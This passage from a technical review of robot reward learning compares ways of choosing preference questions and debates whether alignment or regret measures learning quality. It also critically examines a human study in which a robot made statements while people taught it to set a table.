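where q runs over the possible answers, w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief, and s is the chosen similarity. Under hard cuts, the product of probabilities is one only if both candidates give answer q. A high score therefore means that candidates that would survive the same answer are similar in the respect that matters. The program can reuse one sample of the current belief for every question, without sampling again for each possible answer. If s is the logarithm of the posterior density at w, the rule reduces to information gain.

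The experiments compared versions based on log-likelihood, the ranking measure and EPIC with information gain, using simulated respondents who answered correctly about 95 per cent of the time. In each experiment, the program learned in one setting and was tested for accuracy in another.

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten features had a different distribution in the test setting. Over 50 random sets of true weights, the log-likelihood and ranking versions both beat information gain on both measures. Each version did best on its own measure.
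- In a simulated feeding task, a program learned where to hold a spoon from comparisons with one robot arm, then applied the reward to another arm. The reward depended on the distance to one of 20 possible positions, so it wasn't linear in the unknown position. All three versions beat information gain over 100 runs.
- In a text task, the program learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and then scored comments on a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the 50 sets of preferences were random weights on 11 features, such as sentiment and readability. The log-likelihood version eventually did best even on the ranking measure.

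The largest improvement over information gain was 85 per cent. The researchers scored the methods with the same measures that their rule optimises, so the results mainly show that choosing questions for the intended use helps. They don't show that real users would answer such questions as reliably.

Later work has taken up parts of this idea. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information in a piece of feedback relative to the reward's intended use. Tung and colleagues still choose questions by information gain about the weights, but they ask about imagined environments. They report that this led to rewards that transferred better. In one experiment, they trained on a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass and tested on three other grids. In another, the training map had streets 1 to 5 units long, while the real street maps used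 for testing had streets of up to 405 units. Merker and colleagues, in October 2026, also choose questions by information about the weights, but concentrate on features that the demonstrations left uncertain.

These precautions matter because a belief that causes no regret in one town, like the final arc in the three-route town, can still cause regret in another, which a designer can't detect by testing only in the first.

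### The dispute over measures

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that neither alignment nor regret reliably shows how well a robot has learned. In their example, a robot that steers like a car trades path length against jerky motion. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) have the same alignment with them, a cosine of 0.98. Their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52 on one trip but 0.17 and 0 on a trip to a different goal, so the estimate that is worse on the first trip is better on the second.

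They also prove that regret can be arbitrarily large unless the cosine is exactly one. In addition, a reward that is close to the best in a training environment can be arbitrarily poor in a test environment. Suppose the delivery robot's estimated rate is 2.99, which is almost correct. If a trip offers a choice between N patches of mud and 2.995N extra steps, the robot chooses the mud and loses 0.005N, which grows without limit as N increases.

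The first result needs trajectories whose features can differ without limit. Suppose no two available feature vectors are more than D apart, and w and w* have length one. Since ξ_w is the best trajectory under w, the difference Δ = f(ξ_{w*}) − f(ξ_w) satisfies w·Δ ≤ 0. Therefore

regret(w) = w*·Δ ≤ (w* − w)·Δ ≤ D√(2(1 − w·w*)).

The average regret over a belief is at most D√(2(1 − φ)), by the same argument and the concavity of the square root. High alignment therefore limits regret in any fixed set of environments, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. For (−3, −2) and a choice between one patch and two steps, the bound is 0.59, while the actual regret is 0.32 when w* has length one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they don't study which features would allow a tighter bound.

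They also tested how common the problem is. For each of three tasks, they drew 100 random weight vectors, treated some as true users and all as estimates, and repeated this for 1,000 combinations of user and environment. The table shows the average correlations. Relative reward is the reward collected as a fraction of the best possible.

| Task | Features | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in training with that in testing |
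|---|---|---|---|
| Car-like navigation | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Both measures were weak predictors in the first two tasks, and the correlations varied widely between users. But no program learned the estimates. Two random vectors with non-negative weights typically have a cosine of about 0.8, so most of the estimates were poor. The correlations could differ among estimates that already fit many answers.

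The simulations in *Improving through Interaction* are more favourable to alignment as a measure. The paper compared three ways of choosing questions in eight settings, four with artificial features and four with robot tasks. Average alignment and average regret ranked the methods in the same order in all eight, but the gaps between methods differed in size. When the robot had to learn which voice a user preferred, two methods had alignments of 0.815 and 0.801, but regrets of 0.033 and 0.082. Alignment may therefore be adequate for ranking methods over many simulated users but a poor guide to the loss for one user.

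Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend measuring reward in several test environments, possibly ones chosen to be difficult. They also suggest changing the learned weights after training so that the robot does as well as before in the training environment and as well as possible in the worst test environment.

### Mirenzi and Admoni's human study

Mirenzi and Admoni measured both alignment and regret in their study of people who taught a robot to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They recruited 106 people online and excluded five who took more than 100 minutes. Each of the remaining 101 taught in three conditions, in which the robot made no statements, stated its average belief, or made the statement it estimated would best correct the teacher's model of what it had learned. The order of the conditions varied between participants. The analysis excludes two further blocks in which the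 robot chose the questions.

Participants taught eight of the 16 rounds in each condition, alternating with the simulated co-teacher, which always had access to the robot's belief. In the two statement conditions, participants saw a pair of arrangements before each of their rounds and had to describe the robot's belief in words or answer "not sure".

The first outcome was φ after all 16 rounds. The second was the regret that the participant removed, which the researchers calculated by averaging regret over the robot's belief and adding up the decreases in this average during the participant's own eight rounds. The table compares the targeted statements with the other two conditions. The effect size d_z is again in standard deviations of the within-participant differences.

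| Targeted statements compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed by participants |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | d_z = 0.30, p = 0.006 | d_z = 0.24, p = 0.038 |
| Statements of the average belief | d_z = 0.24, p = 0.018 | d_z = 0.07, p = 0.476 |

Targeted statements therefore beat the robot's average belief on alignment, but not detectably on regret. The two kinds of statement may still differ on regret. With 101 participants, a 95 per cent interval for the effect of 0.07 runs from about −0.13 to 0.27, which includes 0.24. A study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect on alignment was larger than the effect on regret.

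If the two effects do differ, there are at least two possible reasons. First, the outcomes cover different rounds. The final alignment includes the co-teacher's lessons, and a participant's lesson can change how much the co-teacher adds afterwards. The regret outcome leaves out the co-teacher's rounds. Second, the regret outcome depends on how much regret remains when the participant's turn begins, so participants have less to remove in a condition where the robot has already learned more.

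The other reason is that alignment counts errors that don't affect the table. For each object, the reward is

px + qz − s(x² + z²),

where x and z give its position relative to the plate and p, q and s are its three weights. If s is positive, the best position is (p/2s, q/2s), and a misplaced object costs s times its squared distance from there. Doubling all three weights for the fork leaves its best position unchanged. If each object's weights originally form a vector of the same length, this doubling lowers the cosine with w* to 0.94 but causes no regret. Nine weights allow eight independent changes of direction, while three positions have only six coordinates, so two of those changes don't affect the best arrangement. A lesson that corrects the balance between objects can therefore raise φ without removing any regret.

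Comparing regret after all 16 rounds would help distinguish between these explanations, because it would cover the same lessons as final alignment. The results support the claim that targeted statements improved what the robot had learned by the end of the joint teaching. They do not show whether participants' own lessons improved the robot's table setting more than they would have if the robot had only stated its average belief.
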